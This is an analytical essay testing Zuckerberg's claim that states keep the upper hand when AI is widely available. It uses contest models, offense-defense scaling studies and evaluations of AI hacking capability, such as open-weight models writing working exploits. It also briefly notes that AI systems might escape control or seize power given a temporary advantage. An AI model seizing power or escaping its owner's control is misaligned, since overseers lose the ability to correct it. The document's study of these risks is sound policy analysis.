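# Do police and armies keep the advantage when everyone has powerful AI?

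## The claim and what it assumes

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should have access to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some want developers to keep control of these systems and choose who may use them, while others want as many people as possible to have them. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, argued for wide access in an essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay is about "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human capacity, which he expects people to be using within a few years. He thinks the main danger is that a few institutions will have it to themselves. In an interview about the essay, published in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

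Everyone includes criminals and terrorists, though, and Zuckerberg deals with them in a short passage on misuse. People in a free society will have tools that can do good or harm, he writes, "but law enforcement and military have more weapons and intelligence-gathering." With AI these defenders will also have more computing power, from which they will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes they will have better models too. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

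1. Police and armed forces have more weapons than the people who would misuse AI.
2. They gather more intelligence, in the sense of information about threats.
3. They will have more computing power, and so will get more out of the same AI models.
4. In some cases they will also have more advanced models.
5. Therefore they can keep bad actors in check, even when everyone has powerful AI.

The first four lines describe *state advantage*, the lead that police, armed forces and intelligence agencies have over private people in weapons, information, computing power, models and legal authority. Zuckerberg does not list legal authority, but it belongs there because it lets the state do things private people cannot, such as get a warrant to search a suspect's computer.

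### Tools that serve both sides

The argument concerns *dual-use capabilities*, which serve both protection and attack. Zuckerberg gives the example of chemistry, where the skill that lets a scientist design a drug could let someone else design a harmful compound. Finding flaws in software is another example, since an owner can repair a flaw that an intruder could use to get in. This is why he resists restricting what people can do with AI. A restriction that stops the intruder also stops the owner of a small system that no large company will look after.

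How far anyone can restrict a capability depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a *closed model* only through its developer's own service. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked this way, and TIME noted in July 2024 that this lets them monitor use and bar bad actors. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight model*. The weights are the internal values that a model learns in training and that shape its answers (The Nightly, *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*). On the day Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

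Zuckerberg calls this "open source," although strictly that term means more, since people who download Muse Glimmer do not get everything used to make it. For misuse, the weights are what matter. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* points out that anyone, including bad actors, can customize an open-weight model. The developer also cannot recall a copy on someone else's machine.

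With open weights, the argument depends mostly on premise 3. If the best models are free to download, the police have no better model than the people they are chasing, so their lead has to come from *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model. Someone with a thousand times the hardware can run more copies of the model at once, or let it work longer on each problem. Private individuals can buy more inference compute too. Meta, for example, plans a free service for billions of users and an auction for those who want to pay for extra computing power.

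### From "more" to "enough"

All four premises are comparisons, but the conclusion is not. Police already have more weapons and information than any burglar, yet burglaries still happen. The argument needs further assumptions to show that having more is enough, and Zuckerberg leaves most of them unstated.

The claim assumes that the better-resourced side usually wins contests fought with AI, and wins before much damage occurs. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME in 2024, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that an attacker has to get lucky only once while a defender has to get lucky every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill in days, while a treatment can take years to deploy. Replies to the 2026 essay raised the same objection. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* argued that Zuckerberg never explains how the scheme would handle irreversible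 harm, and Open Forum's *Balance of terror* called the scheme a gamble.

The state's resources also have to reach the place under attack. Zuckerberg first uses "the defenders" to mean police and soldiers. A few lines later, when he discusses cybersecurity, the defenders are companies and programmers who repair their own systems. An army's data center doesn't protect a hospital's network unless somebody arranges it. Zuckerberg sees part of this problem and proposes that AI developers lend engineers to the government to strengthen critical infrastructure.

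How well the premises hold depends on the state. They fit the United States well, but the government of a country with young institutions and few resources may have less computing power than a well-funded gang can rent. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME in 2024 that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation pose a much greater danger to such countries.

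Zuckerberg also writes that society ensures that the defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources," which moves from describing their lead to prescribing it. If society has to ensure the lead, then the lead can shrink, and someone has to restore it. Restrictions on the public would do that, but he warns that they lead toward centralization. So the state has to gain instead, and he wants developers to give the government early access to unfinished models. Premise 4 then starts to conflict with the essay's title, because the further the government's models get ahead of the public's, the less true it is that everyone has the same AI.

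### How the state entered the argument

The idea that wide access to AI is itself a safeguard is at least as old as OpenAI, though the early version did not mention police. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, planning the company over dinner in Palo Alto, discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They concluded that many would be safer because the systems would check one another. In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that people should share as broadly and evenly as possible. A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a slightly more guarded version, "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" no longer appears on OpenAI's page.

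The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether a "Dr. Evil" who used the technology would gain power from it as well. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Altman's answer. He said that humanity keeps its Dr. Evils in check because most people are good and act together, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI far stronger than everything else, with nothing to counteract it. In this version, the protection comes from good users and their AIs outnumbering the bad ones.

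Scott Alexander argued in his *Slate Star Codex* essay that a government would probably step in if it noticed someone growing even a quarter as powerful as itself. A person armed with AI could therefore overpower it only by growing faster than it could notice or respond. Alexander's conclusion was the opposite of Zuckerberg's. If AI advances slowly, the government can deal with anyone who abuses it, and there is little need to distribute the technology widely as a safeguard. If AI advances very fast, a malicious person with AI becomes a real threat, and the research should not be shared with him. Alexander also objected that asking who will "use" a superhuman AI assumes that anyone can control one. Zuckerberg's passage on misuse makes the same assumption, since it covers people who misdirect their AI but not AI that escapes its owner's control.

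By January 2024 Meta's own case included a comparison to police and armies. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told TIME in an interview that the strategy was to let progress run so fast that "the bad guys always trail behind". He said smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. The interviewer replied that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that no such monopoly would exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere, but the police still have a legal monopoly on force.

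Both had a point, because the phrase can mean either an exclusive right to use force or a lead in the means of using it. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its *monopoly on legitimate force*, meaning that only the state, and those it authorizes, may rightfully use violence. That right can survive in a country full of private guns, but it does not guarantee that the police will win any particular fight. To win, they need a lead in means, which Zuckerberg assumes they have.

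Zuckerberg first put the claim in terms of computing power in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied a new release of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. "As long as everyone has access to similar generations of models", he wrote, governments and institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less. In that version, the state's advantage came from running similar models on larger computers. By August 2026 he was also counting on weapons, intelligence-gathering and sometimes superior models. A shorter forerunner, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), had appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* two weeks earlier. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he held that wide access was the better answer to most AI risks, including cyberattacks, but treated biological risks as a special case.

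### The other argument: access as a guard against tyranny

Elsewhere in the August essay Zuckerberg starts from the opposite fear. An imbalance between individuals and their government, he writes, can lead to a "loss of freedom or totalitarian state." His remedy is again to give everyone superintelligence, and to restrict a person's use of it only when truly necessary. People so equipped would check the power of businesses and governments as well as each other's. (Tech Policy Press objected that he worries about government and passes over the few companies that control the computing power.)

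He supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, every system would become harder to break into. He argues the same about businesses and lawyers. In each case, people are safe because everyone has the same capability and so no one has an advantage. His passage on misuse instead relies on inequality, since the police hold bad actors in check by having an advantage over them.

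The essay uses "balance of power" in two senses, which obscures the difference between them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted the phrase 23 times in the essay's 6,542 words, apparently including "imbalance of power". Sometimes it means that rivals hold each other in check, and sometimes that one side is ahead, as when the defenders need a "greater balance of power" or when the key to a good future is "a balance of power that favors individuals." Taken at face value, those last two demands conflict, because the first requires the state to be stronger than the people it polices and the second requires the people to be stronger than the state.

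Zuckerberg wants AI developers to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. He also wants personal AI agents to have a fully private mode, in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see what the user is doing or let anyone else see it. These aims conflict, because a developer could not report misuse that takes place in private mode. Zuckerberg concedes there is a strain, and calls the pull between individual freedom and a government able to keep people safe "a constant tension in democracy".

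Part of this tension goes away because citizens usually restrain governments through *liberal democratic checks* rather than by outgunning them. These checks are the means by which citizens, courts, legislatures, the press and officials restrain those who govern. A judge has no army, so a ruling against a ministry works only because other people act on it. Zuckerberg appeals to these institutions when he says that AI needs the kind of balance western democracies already have. But he also wants AI to shift power toward individuals, so it still matters who could overpower whom.

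Both demands can hold if the state outmatches any one person or small group but not a large share of its citizens acting together. Zuckerberg never puts it this way, though he comes close when he writes that the large majority of all machine intelligence must serve people's own goals, which is a claim about people in total rather than any one person. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 million inhabitants and its government has as much AI capability as one million of them combined. The government would then have 20,000 times the capability of a gang of 50, but only a fifth of the capability of a movement of five million.

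The sum is simple, but it depends on four assumptions that are harder to justify. The first is that people's capabilities can be added together. The second is that five million people can act as one, even though they have to build a chain of command and the government already has one. The third is that the government's lead stays limited. If AI lets it command the equivalent of 200 million citizens, no movement in the country can match it. The fourth is that no gang of 50 finds a use of AI that does damage far out of proportion to its size. Alexander's essay in Slate Star Codex opens with a parable about that last possibility. A group of elites, afraid that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb, sends every household instructions for building a bomb from car parts, which will blow up half the planet if the builder makes a mistake. This prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within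 a week.

Whether the reading holds is the question for everything that follows.

### Three opponents inside "everyone"

The answer may differ from one opponent to the next, and the word "everyone" covers at least three.

The premises fit best when the opponent is a lone criminal. The state is far ahead on every count in the list, but it may not know that this person exists. No provider monitors someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and a lead of 20,000 to one doesn't help the police until they know whom to use it on. The outcome therefore depends on how much harm one person can do before anyone notices, and how much of it others can then repair.

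Organized groups, such as criminal gangs, terrorist organizations and professional hacking crews, divide their labor and have the money to buy computing power and hire specialists. They can also work from countries whose police leave them alone. The state is usually still ahead, but by a smaller margin. That margin varies a great deal between a superpower and the poorer countries that Chaudhry had in mind.

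All four premises may also be true when citizens resist their own government, but then the state's advantage is the problem. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," Chaudhry said of the 2024 essay, and he expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to entrench themselves. Governments also decide whom to call a "bad actor," and some have used the label for strikers, reporters and opposition parties. Weapons, intercepted messages and data centers work equally well against a gang and a protest movement. If a state has a decisive lead over gangs, only something other than capability, such as a court order or an officer's refusal to obey, keeps it from using that lead against protesters.

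## When equal tools leave the stronger side ahead

Zuckerberg's argument depends on the idea that if the same AI makes the police and a gang each, say, ten times as effective, the police keep their lead. That is true under some of the formulas economists use for contests like this, but under others the outcome changes even though both sides gained by the same factor.

### Ratios and differences

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns the efforts of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them, with wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns in mind. In the older family, which he took from Gordon Tullock, the chance depends on the ratio of the efforts:

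p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Suppose a state's odds of beating a hostile group equal the ratio of its effort to the group's, raised to the power m. A higher m makes a lead count for more. If the state puts in 100 units of effort and the group puts in 1, the state loses on average one contest in 101 when m = 1, and about one in 10,000 when m = 2.

If both sides get an AI that multiplies their effort by ten, the state has 1,000 units and the group has 10, and the state still wins 99% of the time. Any multiplier that both sides share cancels out, whatever the value of m, so in this model equal tools leave the stronger side ahead.

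In the other family the chance depends on the difference between the efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and k has the same role as m did before. With k = 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, the state's lead of 99 units gives it an 88% chance of winning. If both sides multiply their efforts by ten, the lead grows to 990 units and the group wins about once in 400 million contests. Under this formula, giving everyone the same AI makes the stronger side much safer.

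Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited near-ideal conditions, such as a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information. He thought the difference form suited conflicts with hiding places and poor information, in which the winner gets tired or distracted. Policing looks more like the second case, since criminals hide. But nobody derived either formula from police work, let alone from police work with AI, and nobody knows the right value of m or k. We can use the formulas to work out what follows from an assumption about how strength turns into victory, but not to tell whether the assumption is true.

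### When the weaker side gains more

The two sides' gains cancel out only if both gain by the same factor, and giving them the same model may not do that. *Uplift* is how much AI adds to what a person or group could already do with their earlier tools. A state already employs chemists, programmers and analysts. A small group may have none, so a model that can do these specialists' work could give the group far more uplift than the state.

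Suppose AI doubles the state's effectiveness, from 100 units to 200, and multiplies the group's by 50, from 1 unit to 50. The state is still four times as strong as the group, but in the ratio form with m = 1 it now wins 80% of contests, down from 99%. To get back to 99%, it would need a fiftyfold gain instead of a doubling, perhaps from more computing power or a better model.

The difference form gives the opposite answer for the same numbers. The state's lead grows from 99 units to 150, so with k = 0.02 its chance of winning rises from 88% to 95%. A group that starts from almost nothing can multiply its strength many times and still add less than the state does.

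People can agree on how much AI helps each side and still disagree about who benefits, because the ratio form favors the side whose effort grew by the larger factor, while the difference form favors the side that gained more units. Hirshleifer mentioned that one could attach an "effectiveness coefficient" to each side's effort but left it out as a straightforward generalization, whereas the dispute over AI is mostly about those coefficients.

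### Why doubling both sides may not cancel out

Both formulas treat a contest as a single clash between two totals. But a defender often has many places to protect, and the attacker can choose which to attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens in such cases when both sides invest more.

The *offense-defense balance* measures how much a defender must spend to offset an attacker's spending. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed number for a given era. If an attacker needed $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, they called the balance 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. They dropped that assumption, held the ratio between the two sides' investments fixed, and worked out whether the attacker did better or worse as both investments grew.

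Their main example is the search for *zero-days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D units, the attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of them. The expected number of zero-days, for efforts up to N, is therefore:

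E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender each spend one unit of effort searching for ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. That rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and zero with ten. At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. This changes as effort increases, because the defender eventually finds almost every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

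Their formula counts flaws, but an intruder often needs only one. In a variation on their model, made up here for illustration, each side has the same chance q of finding each of ten flaws, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender misses. The attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
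|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

The middle column matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula exactly. As both sides improve from 50% to 90%, the average number of zero-days falls by almost two thirds, but the attacker's chance of having at least one, shown in the right-hand column, falls by only about a third. The defender has to find nearly every flaw before the attacker usually has no zero-days.

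A lead for the defender lowers these figures, but the risk still rises before it falls. Suppose the defender is always five times as likely as the attacker to find any given flaw. When the defender's chance is 10% and the attacker's is 2%, the attacker gets a usable flaw 17% of the time. When AI raises those chances to 50% and 10%, the attacker's success rate more than doubles, to 40%. At 95% and 19%, it drops to 9%.

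Invasions follow the same curve in Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model. An attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border and needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. At most one unit of troops fits at any point. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with five units each, none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along only part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany went around them, so a wall along the whole border would have been worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it.

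The advantage shifts to defenders only if they can cover every point well enough to stop an attack there. Missile defense probably can't do this, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way when there are too many. When both sides add weapons equally, more missiles hit. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let twenty through.

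Garfinkel and Dafoe left terrorism and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not show that defense eventually wins in the cases that worry people most. It is hard to say what full coverage would mean for a population exposed to a new virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

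Even for software, the result depends on the model's assumption that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. In practice programmers keep adding flaws, and the defender reaches the safe end of the curve only by finding flaws faster than programmers add them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations that lag in security, starts from the finding that attackers lack the capacity to exploit all the available flaws. Such organizations are probably on the part of the curve where better tools for everyone help the attacker.

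Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently works against the defender, though, and that assumption may be weaker when both have equal access. If everyone runs the same model, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders can fix the ones they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that more overlap in the flaws found favors defense. This is a reason to want the public to have the same models as attackers, but it applies only to software.

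In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reported the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that tools will eventually find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software. They worried about the period before that happens. Their model contains no dates, so it doesn't show whether that period would last six months or twenty years.

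### Many attackers

Giving AI to everyone also changes how many people can attempt an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 1% chance each, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts make a success practically certain. To keep the overall chance at 63% with 1,000 attempts, the chance per attempt has to fall to 0.1%, so a tenfold increase in attackers cancels out a tenfold improvement in defense.

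The state in the earlier example won 99% of its contests, and equal tools did not change that figure. If it faces a hundred such groups, it will more likely than not lose to at least one of them. If uneven uplift has cut its chance of winning each contest to 80%, it has about an even chance of losing at least once against only three groups.

Miotti remarks that an attacker has to get lucky only once. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes the idea that attackers always have the edge, and reports near-parity between attack and defense when AI agents competed head-to-head and had to keep their own systems running. But a defender who has even odds against each attack is still likely to lose at least once over a thousand attacks.

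### Control, and attacks that need to succeed once

How much a single loss matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a contest for control, the attacker wants to take and keep something, such as a neighborhood, a port or a government. A gang that wins one shootout doesn't run the city, because the police come back with more people. Relative strength decides the outcome over time, and the ratio and difference formulas are reasonable rough models of this.

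In a single-success attack, the attacker wants to do harm that nobody can undo, such as killing a president or publishing stolen secrets. The police may win in the sense that they arrest the attacker the next morning, but the president is still dead. The number of attempts matters as much as the balance of strength in these attacks. The extreme case is a pandemic started on purpose.

People who each want to poison a reservoir can act without coordinating, but people who want to seize a government have to organize if a lead counts heavily. In Tullock's formula for any number of rivals, each one's chance of winning is its own effort to the power m, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts, each raised to the power m. Suppose m = 2 and a state with 100 units faces 100 separate groups with 1 unit each. The state keeps control with a probability of 99%. If the groups merge into one movement with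 100 units, that probability drops to 50%. (With m = 1, it is 50% either way.) Organizing such a movement takes time and gives the police a chance to notice it.

Many crimes fall in between. A company that loses its files to extortionists may be able to restore them from a backup, at some cost. Society tolerates a steady rate of burglary because each burglary does limited damage and victims can mostly recover. For such harms, the average loss is a better guide than the chance that any harm occurs, and a state that usually wins may be good enough.

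Zuckerberg's comparison of resources is therefore most persuasive for contests for control. For attacks that need to succeed only once, he would also need to show that each attempt's chance of success falls at least as fast as the number of capable attackers rises. A lead in weapons or computing power isn't enough to show this.

### What the newer models change

Models published in 2025 and 2026 describe computer attacks in more detail, and some of their results favor defenders. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, starts from the fact that today's mass attacks are mostly copies, so defenses that stop one copy of a worm usually stop them all. AI agents could instead make every attempt different, so that attempts succeed or fail independently, as the calculation for many attackers assumes.

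Lohn proposes putting several defenses in a row. If each fails with probability p and the attacker has to get past n of them, an attempt succeeds with probability p^n, which shrinks very fast as n grows. With ten weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have about a 0.1% chance of even one success between them. Three more defenses of the same quality keep the chance at about that level against fifty attackers. The required drop in the chance of success per attempt is therefore easy to achieve if defenders can add layers.

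But the layers have to fail independently. A stolen administrator's password might open several at once, so a system designed with ten layers might effectively have perhaps three. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. The layers then only delay the attacker, and the defender has to catch the intruder before the last layer fails. In his example, there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers would cut this to roughly one in 100 million.

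An exponent that steep can also hurt the defender. By the same formula, if AI halved the number of attempts needed to break each layer, about a hundred of the hundred thousand attackers would get through. Lohn's result is a strong argument for layered defense, but a defense that looks nearly perfect is certain to fail if the defender even modestly underestimates the attackers' skill.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue of jobs waiting for repair, with attackers and defenders racing to each new flaw. When the arrival of flaws, the speed of attack and the speed of repair were all multiplied by four, the backlog of open flaws stayed the same, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attackers got to about 41% of the flaws first in both cases. Equal tools preserved the odds in each race,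 as the ratio formula predicts, but the damage quadrupled because there were four times as many races. When only the attackers had AI, there were 13.23 successful attacks per unit of time, so defenders still gained a lot from having it too.

That result depends on AI continuing to find new flaws four times as fast indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead assumed that there is a fixed number of flaws, which searching eventually uses up. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on whether AI-written software contains fewer flaws than the software it replaces.

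*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which equal gains leave the defender much worse off. An unrepaired flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, so the defender must both discover and repair flaws faster than the attackers multiply. At the start, attackers multiply at a net rate of 0.15, while discovery runs at 0.25 and repair, after allowing for the queue, at 0.20. The expected number of attacks per flaw is 34. AI then doubles the rates at which flaws attract attackers and the rates at which defenders discover and repair flaws. Repair rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55. Because attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, the expected number of attacks per flaw has no upper limit.

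This happens because some rates did not double. Attackers still leave a flaw at the old rate after using it, so doubling new arrivals more than triples their net growth. "No upper limit" describes an average, and a few flaws that go unnoticed for a very long time pull that average up. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which interest in a flaw fades, and there the average stays finite. Their numbers are examples and don't describe a real network. They are still enough to disprove the general claim that equal improvement must leave the defender where it was, because the slowest step in a defense limits how fast the whole defense can work.

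Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses the ratio form but adds a second effect of AI. In his model, AI makes attacks more potent and also makes the defender's AI less effective, because attackers study the defenses and adapt to them. The second effect grows as the defender invests more, since attackers have more to undermine, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose part of it by spending more.

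The number of systems under attack matters more. Bono compares how much one more unit of attack raises the risk with how much one more unit of defense lowers it. Suppose the attacker's unit has only a fifth of the effect of the defender's on a single system. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for analyzing warnings among ten systems, the attacker's unit becomes twice as effective as the defender's. If a warning on any system helps protect all the others equally, the attacker's unit again has a fifth of the effect of the defender's, however many systems there are.

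This gives a government a way to use its resources. A hospital can't see attacks on other hospitals, and an organization that shares its warnings bears the burden while others get most of the benefit. Bono argues, without deriving it formally, that organizations will therefore share too little and spend too much on private defenses that push attackers toward someone else. His most pessimistic result also assumes that analysts' attention is scarce. If AI can read the warnings from every system at little extra cost, attackers lose much of their advantage from numbers, and more computing power would help the defender here.

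Attackers may also decide not to try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker who searches for a flaw only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The attacker gives up once the defender finds flaws and ends break-ins fast enough. The defender must be faster when the target is more valuable or when searching costs less, as it does with cheap AI. Someone who wants to cause a disaster and doesn't care about the cost is much harder to deter.

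### Has the balance ever shifted much?

All of this is theory, and there is a historical objection to it. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that the great upsets people keep predicting from new technology don't happen. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, and hackers neither took over the internet nor disappeared. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no visible effect on biological attacks. War deaths per head varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to air strikes. Tabarrok suggested that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend, as when hackers secure their own computers or invaders hold what they conquer.

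The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that the more a new weapon threatens, the more the defender can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier. When accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

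This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers gain a new tool and defenders don't respond. But it holds only if a countermeasure exists, arrives in time, and can be paid for by whoever stands to lose. A navy can afford one, but a small hospital may have much to lose and no money to spend.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* questions the use of war deaths as evidence, because a world total doesn't measure the balance between a particular attacker and defender. Strong defenses can raise the death toll by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. The worst wars have also become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population were unknown before 1600 and happened several times in each century afterwards. One reader answered that this may only show that wars now involve more of the planet. Military historians don't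 generally describe the balance as stable either. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes it as constantly shifting for social, economic and political reasons.

Tabarrok's evidence is also mostly about states and large populations. His point that attackers must defend themselves applies to governments and to gangs that hope to keep operating, but much less to a person who expects to die in the attack. Rapid-fire guns and explosives raised the number of people one such person can kill, regardless of how they affected the balance of power between states such as France and Germany.

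*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough for AI systems that might seize power, and the same applies to human attackers. Suppose a new tool gives attackers a 1% chance each month of a catastrophic success, and defenders need two years to catch up. The chance of at least one success in that time is 21%. In the other 79% of cases the balance recovers, and a historian looking back over the century would see no sign of the shift.

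## What more computing power and newer models buy

Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more hardware than everyone else and sometimes newer models too. Extra hardware mostly lets a defender do more jobs at once. A newer model gives the defender a head start, usually a few months, before anyone can download an equally good one.

### From hardware to ability

A language model reads and writes *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and each token uses computing power. With more tokens, a model can work through more intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling and reports especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

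Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how much extra tokens improve AI models' hacking. It scored each model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of expert human work. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, in The Decoder, reports that raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million lengthened the horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The best models' horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens lengthened the horizon about as much as ten months of model progress.

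Private individuals can afford that increase too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of early 2026, for 100 million tokens at about $85. At that rate, ten million tokens cost less than $10. The state's larger budget matters only if more tokens keep helping beyond what a criminal can afford.

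Extra tokens stopped helping on one long test. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain such a long plan. In either case, a defender with a thousand times the hardware would probably have gained little by running the same model longer, and would have needed a better one.

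Another way to use computing power is to attempt a task many times, which raises the chance of at least one success, just as adding attackers does. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies add less than a hundred independent attempts would. Somebody also has to recognize which attempt worked. A hacker finds out quickly, because he gets into the target computer. A police analyst who asks a thousand copies of a model which of a million people is planning an attack has no quick way to check their answers. Extra computing power therefore probably helps more with finding flaws in software than with finding dangerous people, which is the job Zuckerberg mainly has in mind for the police.

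A team of AI agents, meaning copies of a model that use tools and pass work to one another, can also split up a job. The speedup depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a tenth of it does, ten agents finish about five times as fast as one, and a thousand still finish less than ten times as fast. Checking the code of 10,000 programs splits up almost perfectly, but following one suspect doesn't, because the next step depends on what the suspect does and sometimes on when a judge signs a warrant.

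The state's surplus is therefore most useful for jobs that consist of many separate pieces that can each be checked. In a test reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model wrote working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A gang can pay for a few of those, but a government could spend $10 million on 10,000 searches of that size, covering the software of hospitals, water companies and banks. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender gains the advantage only once it finds nearly every flaw. Spending on this scale could achieve that, provided that somebody then repairs the flaws.

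### Why leaders tend to stay ahead

Newer models are a different kind of advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the developers who spend most can keep a lead even while their abilities spread to everyone else. They write the performance p of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same i yields a higher p every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

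Reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. The same amount of money also buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist all keep their spending constant. At first none of them can build a model that finds serious software flaws. Then the company can, later the firm, and eventually the hobbyist. By that time the company's models can do things that the other two's models can't. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.

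The biggest spenders should also encounter dangerous abilities before others do, which gives them time to test the model, warn others and build defenses. In a head-to-head contest, even a small lead may matter a lot. In automated trading, for example, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. So far this supports Zuckerberg, though the leaders in Pilz and colleagues' argument are companies, because they spend the most on training.

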